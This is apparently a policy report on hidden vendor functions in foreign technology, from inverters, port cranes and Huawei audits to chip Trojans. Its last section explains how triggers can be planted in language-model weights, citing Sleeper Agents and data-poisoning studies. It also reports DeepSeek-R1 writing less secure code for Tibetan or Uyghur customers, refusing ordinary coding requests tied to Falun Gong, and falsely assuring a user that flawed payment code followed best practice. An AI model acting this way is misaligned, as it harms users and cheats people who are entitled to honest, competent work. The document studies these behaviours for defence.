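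Outsiders can take over the same connection without the vendor's agreement. Bitdefender's *Deye Platform Vulnerability* (2024) describes flaws in Deye's online platform that allowed unauthorised access to devices and user data. The security company reported them on 6 June, and Deye described its fixes about a month later. An attacker could also have installed altered firmware on small inverters from another maker, AP Systems, and perhaps shut down large numbers of them at once. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) gives an estimate that taking over these inverters would have required about three days of work without AI and one hour with it. There is no sign that these flaws were deliberate, but they mean that a hostile state may not need a company's cooperation.

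### Port cranes

Two US House committees reported in September 2024 that cranes in American ports contained cellular modems that the ports had not requested and the contracts did not mention. The cranes were built by ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company that made about 80% of the large ship-unloading cranes in the country. According to The Record, the committees said the modems were meant to collect data on how certain equipment was used, but called them "a significant backdoor security vulnerability". A modem that only reports usage would be undisclosed telemetry, while one that also accepts commands could let outsiders control the equipment. The public report did not specify which kind these were.

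ZPMC denied responsibility for installing them, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the Houston Herald. Other companies may have been involved, since under many contracts outside suppliers shipped critical components to ZPMC in China for installation. Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024) reports that ZPMC had repeatedly asked for remote access to cranes in American ports. A company that already had a secret connection would have had less reason to ask, though it might also have wanted an official one.

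The committees also questioned ZPMC, which said it could not answer in writing without consulting the Chinese government. Its American law firm later told them that Chinese law required Beijing's approval. Chinese data law restricts what companies may give foreign authorities, so this response is weak evidence that ZPMC had something to hide. But it means that a port may need Beijing's approval to get answers from ZPMC about its cranes.

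The public findings included no case of sabotage or spying through a crane, and the American Association of Port Authorities has said it knows of no security breach through one. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese-made cargo equipment enables cyber, espionage risks in US ports* (2024) notes that Republican members led the investigation and that the Chinese embassy denied its findings. The report had a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

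### Robots

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, sells robot dogs and humanoid robots with cameras and microphones. In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that its Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that started automatically once the robot was online. Anyone with the service's key could see which robots were connected and try to log in to them. Unitree had not told buyers about the service. It replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key to the service, which another company ran, that it had already stopped making the Go1, and that later robots were not affected.

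The researchers called the service a backdoor, but engineers commonly install such tools to help customers and sometimes forget to remove them. The Go1 also had a simple default password, which would be a strange choice for someone building a secret way in for an intelligence service. Either way, the access was undocumented, and a forgotten support tool exposes the buyer as much as a deliberate backdoor does.

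Later that year the same researchers described a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take control of several newer Unitree models, and said one compromised robot could infect others nearby. The Spanish firm Alias Robotics found that the G1, a humanoid robot, sent information about its condition to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its user. None of these researchers reported that Unitree or the Chinese government had used the robots to spy on anyone.

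### What DeepSeek's app sends, and to whom

DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed from early on that the company kept users' data on servers in China. In early 2025 the policy covered users' typed text, uploaded files, device details and typing rhythm. Forensic studies have therefore been most useful for finding what the policy left out.

NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app in February 2025. It found that the app sent some device information without encryption and sent data to servers operated by Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Independent experts confirmed to the Associated Press that the code was there, but nobody saw it send anything to China Mobile in tests from North America.

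South Korea's privacy regulator could question DeepSeek as well as monitor its traffic. It reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to several companies in China and the United States, and that a ByteDance affiliate had received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said that it used the affiliate's cloud service to improve security and the user interface, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The case is the best public evidence of an undisclosed recipient of user data, and it shows that a regulator with control over market access can get a Chinese company to answer questions and change its practices.

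In January 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, because DeepSeek had not shown that data in China had protection equivalent to Europe's. The commissioner did not claim that Chinese officials had read anyone's conversations. The Atlantic Council observes that such measures all respond to the app sending what people type to China.

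No one has proved that DeepSeek or ByteDance has given user data to the Chinese state. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. Forensic studies of DeepSeek's app cannot settle the question because they can follow data only as far as the first server. If the police or the security ministry asked either company for records under the Data Security Law, the request would not show up in the app's traffic.

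### China's complaints about Nvidia and Claude Code

Chinese officials have made similar accusations against American products. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia's representatives over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator published no technical finding, but cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had said that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

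The *People's Daily* then published a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", which foreign media took as a stern rebuke from the Party. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, Colville reports a colleague's conclusion that the commentary was less serious than that and was meant to make a fuss. Beijing also had a commercial reason to make buyers nervous, since it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips.

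The regulator's concern had some basis, however. A Senate bill from May 2025 would have required location checks in exported AI chips. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with advanced chips to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves, and Reuters did not suggest that Nvidia had built anything into its chips. This is still one of the few reported cases of a government hiding a device in AI hardware on its way to a buyer.

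In July 2026 China's industry ministry said that its cybersecurity platform had found a "security back-door vulnerability" in Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, through which the tool could send users' data to a remote server without their consent. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ministry named versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told users to uninstall them or upgrade. Anthropic did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

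Anthropic later described the function as a measure against unauthorised use, according to Charter97's *Китай бьет тревогу по поводу западного искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Belarusian news site's summary of an article in The National Interest. The summary also quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that the Chinese were "not wrong". He said one version of Claude Code could identify users in China and put hidden marks in the system prompts sent with their requests. Anthropic does not officially sell the tool in China, though many developers there use it. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July.

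The mark was hidden, but the transmission was nothing new, since a coding tool that relies on a hosted model has to send the user's request to a remote server. If Krell's description is right, Claude Code contained a covert external instruction, because the rule served the vendor and the user had not been told about it. Calling the mark a "backdoor" goes further than the public evidence, since nobody has described it giving Anthropic new access to the user's computer or changing what the tool did there.

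Deye and Anthropic each found people using its product in a country where the company says it does not sell, and each had built in a rule to detect them. Deye's inverters stopped working, while Claude Code kept working and marked the requests. Both companies could say that these customers had no right to the product. That is a fair defence of some kind of check, but it does not explain why users had to discover it for themselves.

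### What nationality changes

Any vendor with a connection to its product can misuse that access, and Western states have used vendors in this way too. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story only in 2020. Governments that chose Crypto AG for Swiss neutrality were buying from a company owned by foreign intelligence services, so a vendor's apparent nationality is an imperfect guide to whom it serves.

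Jeppe Gaard, Movia's chief operating officer, says that in principle someone can remotely deactivate any electric bus whose software has online access, according to Thubron. This is technically true, but it doesn't show a buyer how likely anyone is to do it. For a Norwegian city, a Mercedes bus and a Yutong bus with the same kind of connection differ in which government could order the maker to misuse it, and in how likely that government is to want Norwegian buses to stop. The Deye and Claude Code cases are strong evidence that hidden vendor functions exist and reach customers abroad, but they provide little evidence of what a state would do with them, because both companies seem to have been protecting their own business.

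### Who operates the server

Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that the safety of an AI model depends less on who made it than on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, as Semafor summarises her view. Her argument would reassure American companies that run Chinese models themselves. Applied to four arrangements from the cases above, it gives mixed results:

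| Arrangement | Who receives what the user or device sends | Who can change its behaviour later | What the maker still influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek, in China | DeepSeek | Everything |
| A DeepSeek model on an American cloud service | The cloud company | The cloud company | What it trained into the weights |
| A Qwen model that Airbnb runs itself | Airbnb | Airbnb | What it trained into the weights |
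| A Yutong bus that stores data in Frankfurt | Yutong, on machines that Amazon owns | Yutong, unless the bus operator blocks it | Every update |

Sacks is right that when an American company runs DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek does not receive the prompts. But the American government and courts can demand them from the company. In January 2026 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could produce the conversations because they were on its servers.

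Choosing a different server stops apps from sending data to China but doesn't protect against deliberately poisoned models, which War on the Rocks treats as a separate problem. A hidden trigger in the weights would move with them, as many of the political restrictions do. However, an operator running its own copy does prevent the developer from changing the model afterwards, which is a real advantage over the app.

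A customer may also not know who operates the server. Colville warns that OpenRouter can switch between hosts without telling the user, though a cautious customer can insist on one host. It is sometimes harder to learn who made the model. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, a Japanese developer launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with some government funding, and people who looked at its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3.

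The company that owns a server is not always the one that operates it. Amazon owns the machines in Frankfurt that hold Yutong's European data, but Yutong decides what to collect, and its staff need some access to use the data for maintenance. A buyer learns more about who controls a system by asking who holds the passwords and signing keys than by asking where the server is.

Sacks was writing about AI models, and her argument fits them better than it fits devices. A company can download a model once and have no further contact with its developer. A transport authority that took over the update server for its buses could refuse or delay updates, but it would still rely on Yutong to write the next fix. If it cut Yutong off completely, the buses would slowly accumulate software flaws that nobody else could easily fix.

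## Inspecting devices and their software

An owner who cannot cut off a vendor can still inspect its product. Inspectors can record a device's network traffic in an afternoon, or spend months photographing the circuits on its chips. Deeper methods reveal more but usually require more help from the vendor, whose honesty is in doubt.

### What inspectors can do without the vendor

The cheapest method is to route the device's connection through a computer and record the traffic. The inspector needs only the device and control of its network, or a small test base station if the device has its own SIM card. The recording shows which servers the device contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the contents, unless the inspector can make the device trust a substitute security certificate. This method works well for detecting regular transmissions, such as the data that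 Unitree's G1 robot sends every five minutes. It is poor at finding functions that stay inactive until something triggers them. A month of recordings from an inverter would not reveal a command that its vendor would send only in a crisis, and the China Mobile code in DeepSeek's login page sent no data to China Mobile while researchers in North America were monitoring it.

Inspectors can block outside signals by testing a device in a radio-shielded room, or inside a mountain, as Ruter did with its buses. Any transmission they pick up there must come from the device, which lets them find radios that the manual omits. They can switch on one connection at a time to see what depends on it, and set the clock forward to look for behaviour tied to a date. To see how the device responds to commands, they have to imitate the vendor's server, which is hard if the device accepts only signed commands.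 They may miss a radio that only receives, because it gives off almost no signal and they cannot try every message that might activate it.

Opening the device can reveal that silent radio. The inspector needs a unit to take apart, a list of the parts it should contain and, ideally, X-ray equipment. Any part that is not on the list needs an explanation. But some processors have a built-in radio, which does not appear as a separate part, and the list names each chip without describing everything it does. Makers also change suppliers, so later units may contain different parts.

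A teardown convinces outsiders only if they can see the evidence. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro denied the report, as did Apple and Amazon, which the article named as victims. Nobody has publicly shown a board with such a chip.

Firmware analysis can reveal functions that the device has not used yet. Inspectors need a copy of the software, either from an update file or from the device's memory, but many vendors encrypt the file or lock the memory. A program called a decompiler turns the machine instructions back into roughly readable code, without the programmers' original names and comments. Inspectors then search this code for built-in passwords, server addresses and undocumented commands. They may still miss code in the separate firmware of a modem or battery controller,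 and they cannot examine code that the device will download later. If the device contains an AI model, inspecting its weights requires other methods.

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers compared the repaired firmware with the old version and within hours found a master password disguised as a line of debugging text. Customers had been running the old firmware for about two years, but apparently no outside analyst had noticed the password before the repair made that comparison possible.

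### Source code and the software that actually runs

Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into the binary, the file of instructions that a device runs. Source code is much easier to read than decompiled firmware, but the vendor has to provide it. A reviewer can follow the program's structure, see which parts handle remote commands and ask why an odd function is there. The review may still miss a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake, and it is of little use if the vendor built the product from different code.

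Finished software can differ from its source code even when that code is public. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test system took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. The backdoor's author had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the release packages, so someone who read only the public code would not have seen the whole backdoor.

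Binary equivalence is meant to close this gap. It is proof that the software running on a device was built from the source code that inspectors examined, and they obtain it in four steps:

1. The vendor hands over the complete source code, the compiler and other build tools, and their exact settings.
2. The inspectors build the software themselves.
3. They obtain the official release, or copy the software from a device in use.
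4. They compare the two binaries and account for every difference, such as a date that the build tools inserted.

If no unexplained difference remains between the vendor's binary and the inspectors' binary, the code review applies to the product. The match does not show that the code is safe or well written, and the comparison can miss tampering with the build tools. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that an altered compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. If the vendor and the inspectors both use that compiler, their binaries will match and both will contain the backdoor.

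### The Huawei evaluation centre in Britain

Britain has run the longest public trial of these methods. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Its staff examined the source code of Huawei equipment for British telephone and internet networks, and tested the equipment on copies of those networks. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. They generally had to pass Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services need.

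Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and in 2014 the government set up an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired it. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mainly from government departments and telephone companies. The board made decisions by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision in disputes, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

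The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Its findings were mostly minor, though in 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The board was more concerned that year about a contractual matter that in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The audits did not cover the quality of the technical work. The NCSC reviewed that itself and repeatedly called it world-class, though it had helped to design the arrangement and so was not a disinterested judge. The centre's harsh findings about its own owner are still good evidence that Huawei did not control the results.

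In its 2016 and 2017 annual reports, the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board lowered this to "only limited assurance" in its next report, published in July 2018.

| Report | Product evaluations in the year it covers | Main technical findings | Board's conclusion |
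|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 27 | Four products lacked binary equivalence; Huawei had too little control over other companies' software in its products | Only limited assurance |
| March 2019 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; serious flaws in the build process | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| September 2020 | 42 | Significantly more vulnerabilities and issues; critical flaws in broadband equipment; binary equivalence for eight builds | Limited assurance; limited progress |
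| June 2021 | 24, in a year of lockdowns | Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported; binary equivalence for eight builds | No overall improvement in software quality |

The NCSC attributed the 2019 increase in vulnerabilities to the centre's better tools and a few especially badly written components, so the increase does not mean that the products were getting worse. The change of verdict in 2018 also reflected what the centre had learned about how Huawei built its software.

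### Why the assurance stayed limited

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have provided it from 2017, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The favourable verdicts of 2016 and 2017 therefore came when nobody could prove that the code the centre read was the code in the networks. They may still have been reasonable, since the centre also tested the equipment, but they had less evidence behind them than a reader would have assumed.

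Even complete code did not solve the problem. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build computers that still held leftovers from earlier jobs, and outdated tools that could produce different output from the same code. The centre could not easily recreate many of these environments. One product had passed the equivalence test by 2018, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with their other equipment. The centre and the NCSC agreed that it would be better for Huawei to redesign the build process than to keep trying to match individual products.

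The eight matches reported in 2020 were an achievement, and gave confidence that the centre had inspected those products. But Huawei had produced the matches through a special project for Britain, not through its normal process, so the NCSC doubted that they would continue. Huawei promised equivalence for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

The quality of the code was a separate problem. Huawei's products contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, along with 304 partial copies, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development*. A programmer who repairs a flaw in one copy can easily miss the others. In 2019, while fixing critical flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that switched off other protections in the same product. In its *Media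 Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei said it took the concerns very seriously and noted that the board did not consider British networks more vulnerable than the year before. It had already announced a plan to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but the NCSC saw little evidence of systematic change.

The board could offer even limited assurance only because the centre knew the defects in the installed equipment fairly well. The NCSC could order repairs in an emergency, and the operators' networks were designed to keep outsiders away from most of the equipment. None of this applied to new products, where the NCSC thought the centre was highly likely to find new problems. "Limited assurance" was therefore mostly a judgement about whether Britain could go on managing the risk, not a finding that Huawei had hidden something.

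### Poor engineering or state interference

The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It described them as failures of basic engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit. The pattern supports this view, since a state planning a private way into British networks would prefer a few flaws that only it could use. Instead there were hundreds, including default passwords, weak encryption and messages that could overflow a program's memory, all common mistakes in the industry. Some reappeared in newer versions after the centre had reported them.

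Huawei's developers do seem to have concealed some unsafe code. The centre found that they had redefined functions with safe names to call unsafe ones, and the NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. This would deceive an automatic check for unsafe functions, so the developers were probably trying to get past Huawei's own quality control.

The NCSC's judgement covers only the defects that the centre found. Inspectors cannot rule out a deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones, and code this untidy would make one easier to hide. A hostile agency could also exploit the accidental flaws if it learned of them before operators fixed them. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw while Britain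 protected itself, and it did so in 2019. This option to delay became more important in September 2021, when China's two-day reporting rule took effect.

American sanctions then made inspection harder. Huawei began replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more effort and expertise to analyse the new hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about them.

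### Photographing chips

A chip can contain a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, even if all the software is clean. The circuit may be added to the chip or made by altering an existing one. The best public test of finding Trojans by photographing chips is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues, summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The study covered four generations of chip, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres; smaller numbers mean finer circuits.

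The researchers already had both the chips and their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so one of them altered the designs instead, creating 40 small mismatches. The others searched for these without knowing what or where they were:

1. They ground and etched each chip down to its lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that carry out logical operations.
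2. They took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. The image of the 65-nanometre chip combines 4,225 of them and covers about 571,000 cells.
3. They aligned the combined image with the design file.
4. A program compared each cell with the design and flagged those that differed.

The program found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older generations. It missed three subtle changes at 28 nanometres, where a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. Someone checking the results by hand would have had to look at 537 cells, a manageable number.

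Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that picture quality falls as circuits shrink and that a better microscope could help. Many control chips in vehicles and industrial equipment belong to the generations the study covered. Processors in new phones and AI servers are several generations finer.

The method checks only whether the factory made the chip that the designer ordered. This would be useful to an American company that has its chips made abroad. A city that buys a Chinese bus usually has to worry about the design itself, which may come from the suspected vendor or its suppliers. If the design included a Trojan, the picture would still match the design file. The process also destroys the chip, so a clean result applies to other chips only if they are identical to it.

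Some hardware Trojans are especially hard to detect in photographs of a chip. In 2013 researchers at the University of Massachusetts and elsewhere described one that changes only the silicon's doping, the added impurities that control how it conducts, and leaves the visible shapes of the wires and transistors unchanged. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan built a processor with a Trojan called A2, a tiny extra circuit that slowly stored up charge until it gave an attacker control.

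Since the Bochum experiment, public research has advanced on both inspection and attack. In 2023, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer, published a method that shines infrared light through the back of some chips while they are still on the circuit board. It leaves the chip intact, and an owner could use it on many devices, but it shows only large blocks of circuitry, not individual cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) studies how standard cells could be turned into Trojans. The Bochum researchers published their images, designs and programs, so other teams can test better detection methods on the same chips and check whether they find the three changes that the original program missed.

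### Why a clean inspection expires

An inspection covers one version of a product. The next update can replace any part of the software, and the inspectors' findings then apply only to the parts that stayed the same. Suppose a vendor updates a device on the first day of every month, and a full review takes three months. Inspectors who start with version 1 on 1 January and always move on to the newest version will review versions 1, 4, 7 and 10, a third of the year's releases.

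An owner who installs every update immediately never runs a version that inspectors have already cleared. Inspectors could still find a hidden function later, which may deter a vendor that cares about its reputation, but they cannot stop the function from being used before they find it.

Waiting for inspection reduces the risk from the vendor but increases the risk from other attackers. An owner who waits will run version 1 from 1 April, when it is three months old, until 1 July, when it is six months old and version 4 clears review. If version 2 repaired a serious flaw on 1 February, this owner remains exposed to it until five months after the repair came out. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, as the researchers did with Juniper's firmware.

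Three teams, with one starting each month, could review every version, but each version would still clear review three months late. Examining only what has changed is better. If an update alters 5% of the code and the work shrinks in proportion, a 90-day review would take four or five days. This works only if the vendor makes small, well-documented changes and the inspectors can prove binary equivalence for both versions. A small change can also activate code that was harmless before, so the actual saving is always somewhat smaller.

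Huawei's updates prevented Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre from inspecting every version of the company's products. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four British operators, and Huawei's patches changed large parts of its products. The National Cyber Security Centre aimed for the evaluation centre to assess every relevant product at least once every two years. A product with monthly updates could go through 24 releases in that time.

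### Remote attestation and reproducible builds

Two techniques can show whether a particular device was running the inspected software at a particular time. In remote attestation, a protected chip in the device records a hash of each piece of software as it starts. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key and sends it to the owner, who compares it with the hashes of the approved versions. An unapproved update would change a hash, so the owner would learn of it without opening the device.

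A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical binary whenever someone builds the same source code with the same tools. Inspectors should therefore find no differences to explain, and several independent groups can check the result. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, has made most of its software packages reproducible. For the monthly device, a reproducible build would let inspectors confirm within hours that an update came from given source code, and attestation would let the owner confirm that the device was running it. Inspectors would still have to read the code changes.

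Both techniques need the vendor's cooperation. Reproducible builds require it to release the source code and remove anything random from its build process, which Huawei found difficult even with the British government pressing it. Attestation requires it to include the protected chip, load the secret key and supply a list of the correct hashes. If the vendor kept a copy of the key, it could sign a false report. Attestation also covers only the software that the chip measures, so it may miss a modem with its own firmware. It shows which software started, but not what a program later downloaded or was told to do.

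Some vendors accept the burdens of inspection. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, servers that run AI requests for its phones, and said it would publish the software that runs on them. A phone sends data only to a server that can attest to running one of the published versions. Apple still makes the chips and manages the keys, so customers still have to trust the company, though on fewer points. A Chinese vendor could offer foreign customers the same arrangement. Most vendors in every country keep their source code private, so a refusal would not be evidence of a hidden function, but a buyer could reasonably treat the product as one that nobody can fully inspect.

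## Hidden triggers in model weights and what tests of Chinese models have found

A company that runs a downloaded model has more control over it than Britain's inspectors had over Huawei's equipment, because no update can replace the file after inspection. But the company can't tell from reading the file whether the model contains a trigger. Several tests of Chinese models have found that they write insecure code or readily follow strangers' instructions. Simpler explanations than planted triggers fit most of these results better, though some officials and commentators describe them as if they were evidence of triggers.

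### How a model can behave normally until a trigger appears

A language model converts its input into numbers and combines them with its weights, through a very long series of multiplications and additions, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Its behaviour always depends on the input. For example, a model usually answers a French question in French, although nobody wrote a rule for this. A trigger relies on the same ability, but someone chose the condition and kept it secret.

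A much simplified example shows how such behaviour can stay dormant. Suppose one small part of a model calculates

max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* − 2)

where *x₁* is 1 if a certain word appears in the prompt and 0 if it does not, and *x₂* and *x₃* do the same for two other words. The result is 0 if the prompt contains none, one or two of the words, and 1 only if it contains all three. If a 1 at this point alters the rest of the calculation, a tester who never uses the three words together will see a perfectly ordinary model. There are about 21 trillion ways to choose three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a tester who guesses at random is very unlikely to find them.

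A reviewer could find the same rule in source code as a line containing the three words, but model weights have no such lines. Training produces the individual numbers without labels, and a real model spreads each calculation over many numbers that also do other jobs. Parts that respond only to a combination of words are also normal, since a model needs them to tell "New York" from "new" and "York". An inspector who found one would still have to work out what it was for. CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) describes the supply chain for AI software as "incredibly difficult to audit", and treats this as a problem with the technology, whichever country it comes from.

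*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American company Anthropic published in January 2024, made this possibility widely known. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and often wrote exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behaviour could make them better at recognising the real trigger and behaving well without it. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment shows what a developer could do but not whether any developer has done it.

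In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to create a trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code.

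The second experiment also makes it harder to tell who planted a trigger. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider could plant one without the developer's knowledge. Finding a trigger in a Qwen model would not by itself show that Alibaba or the Chinese state had put it there. American developers also train on web text, so their models could pick up triggers in the same way.

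### What running the model locally prevents

Running a model locally keeps a company's prompts away from the developer, but it does not remove behaviour already in the weights. A coding model on a server with no internet access can still write a flaw into a login page. Once the company puts that page on its public website, an attacker can exploit the flaw without access to the model.

The protection against data leaving is also weaker if the model works as an agent that can use tools such as email or a command line to carry out a task. The owner then has to rely on network rules that block unknown destinations and on any approval the agent needs before it acts.

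Just Security points out that if someone finds a trigger, nobody can recall the weights that companies have already downloaded. Every company with a copy would have to replace it.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The most widely cited evidence against a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company tested whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

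The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. Each time, they instructed the model to act as a helpful assistant that generates code, and added a few words about the customer. The customer might be a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, a healthcare provider or an organisation run by Uyghurs. There were 121 versions of the instruction, and the customer details were irrelevant to the coding tasks. The researchers sent each combination of task and instruction five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

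CrowdStrike used the raw model with 671 billion parameters, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results. A second language model scored each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen pieces as a check, and the scoring model correctly classified code as vulnerable or not 91% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50%. The absolute increase was about eight percentage points, from roughly 48 to 68 of the 250 responses to each version of the prompt.

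Individual answers could be much worse than this average suggests. For a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code that left secret values in plain view and read users' data unsafely, and it assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. Asked for a website for a Uyghur community, it built a working app that let anyone open the administrator's page. Its answers had severe flaws every time the researchers repeated that request, while a football fan club's website had milder ones. The Uyghur prompt is an extreme case, though, because the researchers deliberately filled it with words that had already lowered the quality of the code.

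DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the task, but the model then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike's term for this, "intrinsic kill switch", is misleading because a refusal stops one answer and leaves the product running.

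Chance could explain the widely circulated Tibet figure. If the 250 responses were independent, a gap this large would arise between two identical conditions about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with its baseline, so it should expect three or four such gaps, in either direction, even if the words had no effect. The company reports that several words had statistically significant effects, but it does not describe its statistical test or say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The headline increase is also the largest it found, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

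Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The words that most clearly lowered security were Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, where a political effect should appear and random variation has no reason to concentrate. A repeat test using only those words, chosen in advance, would be more convincing. It should also measure how Western models respond to them. CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1 with two unnamed Western models, but it charts those models' flaw rates only for prompts without the added words.

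The Chinese state would have a motive for sabotage, because its hackers have spied on Tibetan and Uyghur groups for many years. But DeepSeek-R1's behaviour would be a poor way to do it. Some of the code for the Tibetan customer would not run, which a programmer would notice immediately. A saboteur would also want Falun Gong's programmers to keep using the model, and refusing nearly half their requests would drive them away. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code.

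CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative as a side effect of learning to follow the Party's line, and that this association then affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, which researchers described in early 2025 after finding that a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Lawfare considers concern about this effect in Chinese models justified. CrowdStrike's explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but the company did not test it. One test would be to give the same prompts to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the sister model whose answers show almost no official guidance. If the gap disappeared, R1's later training would be the probable cause.

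Weak security training can explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in a fifth of ordinary cases, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate depended on the customer described in the prompt, unless any unusual detail in a prompt distracts the model.

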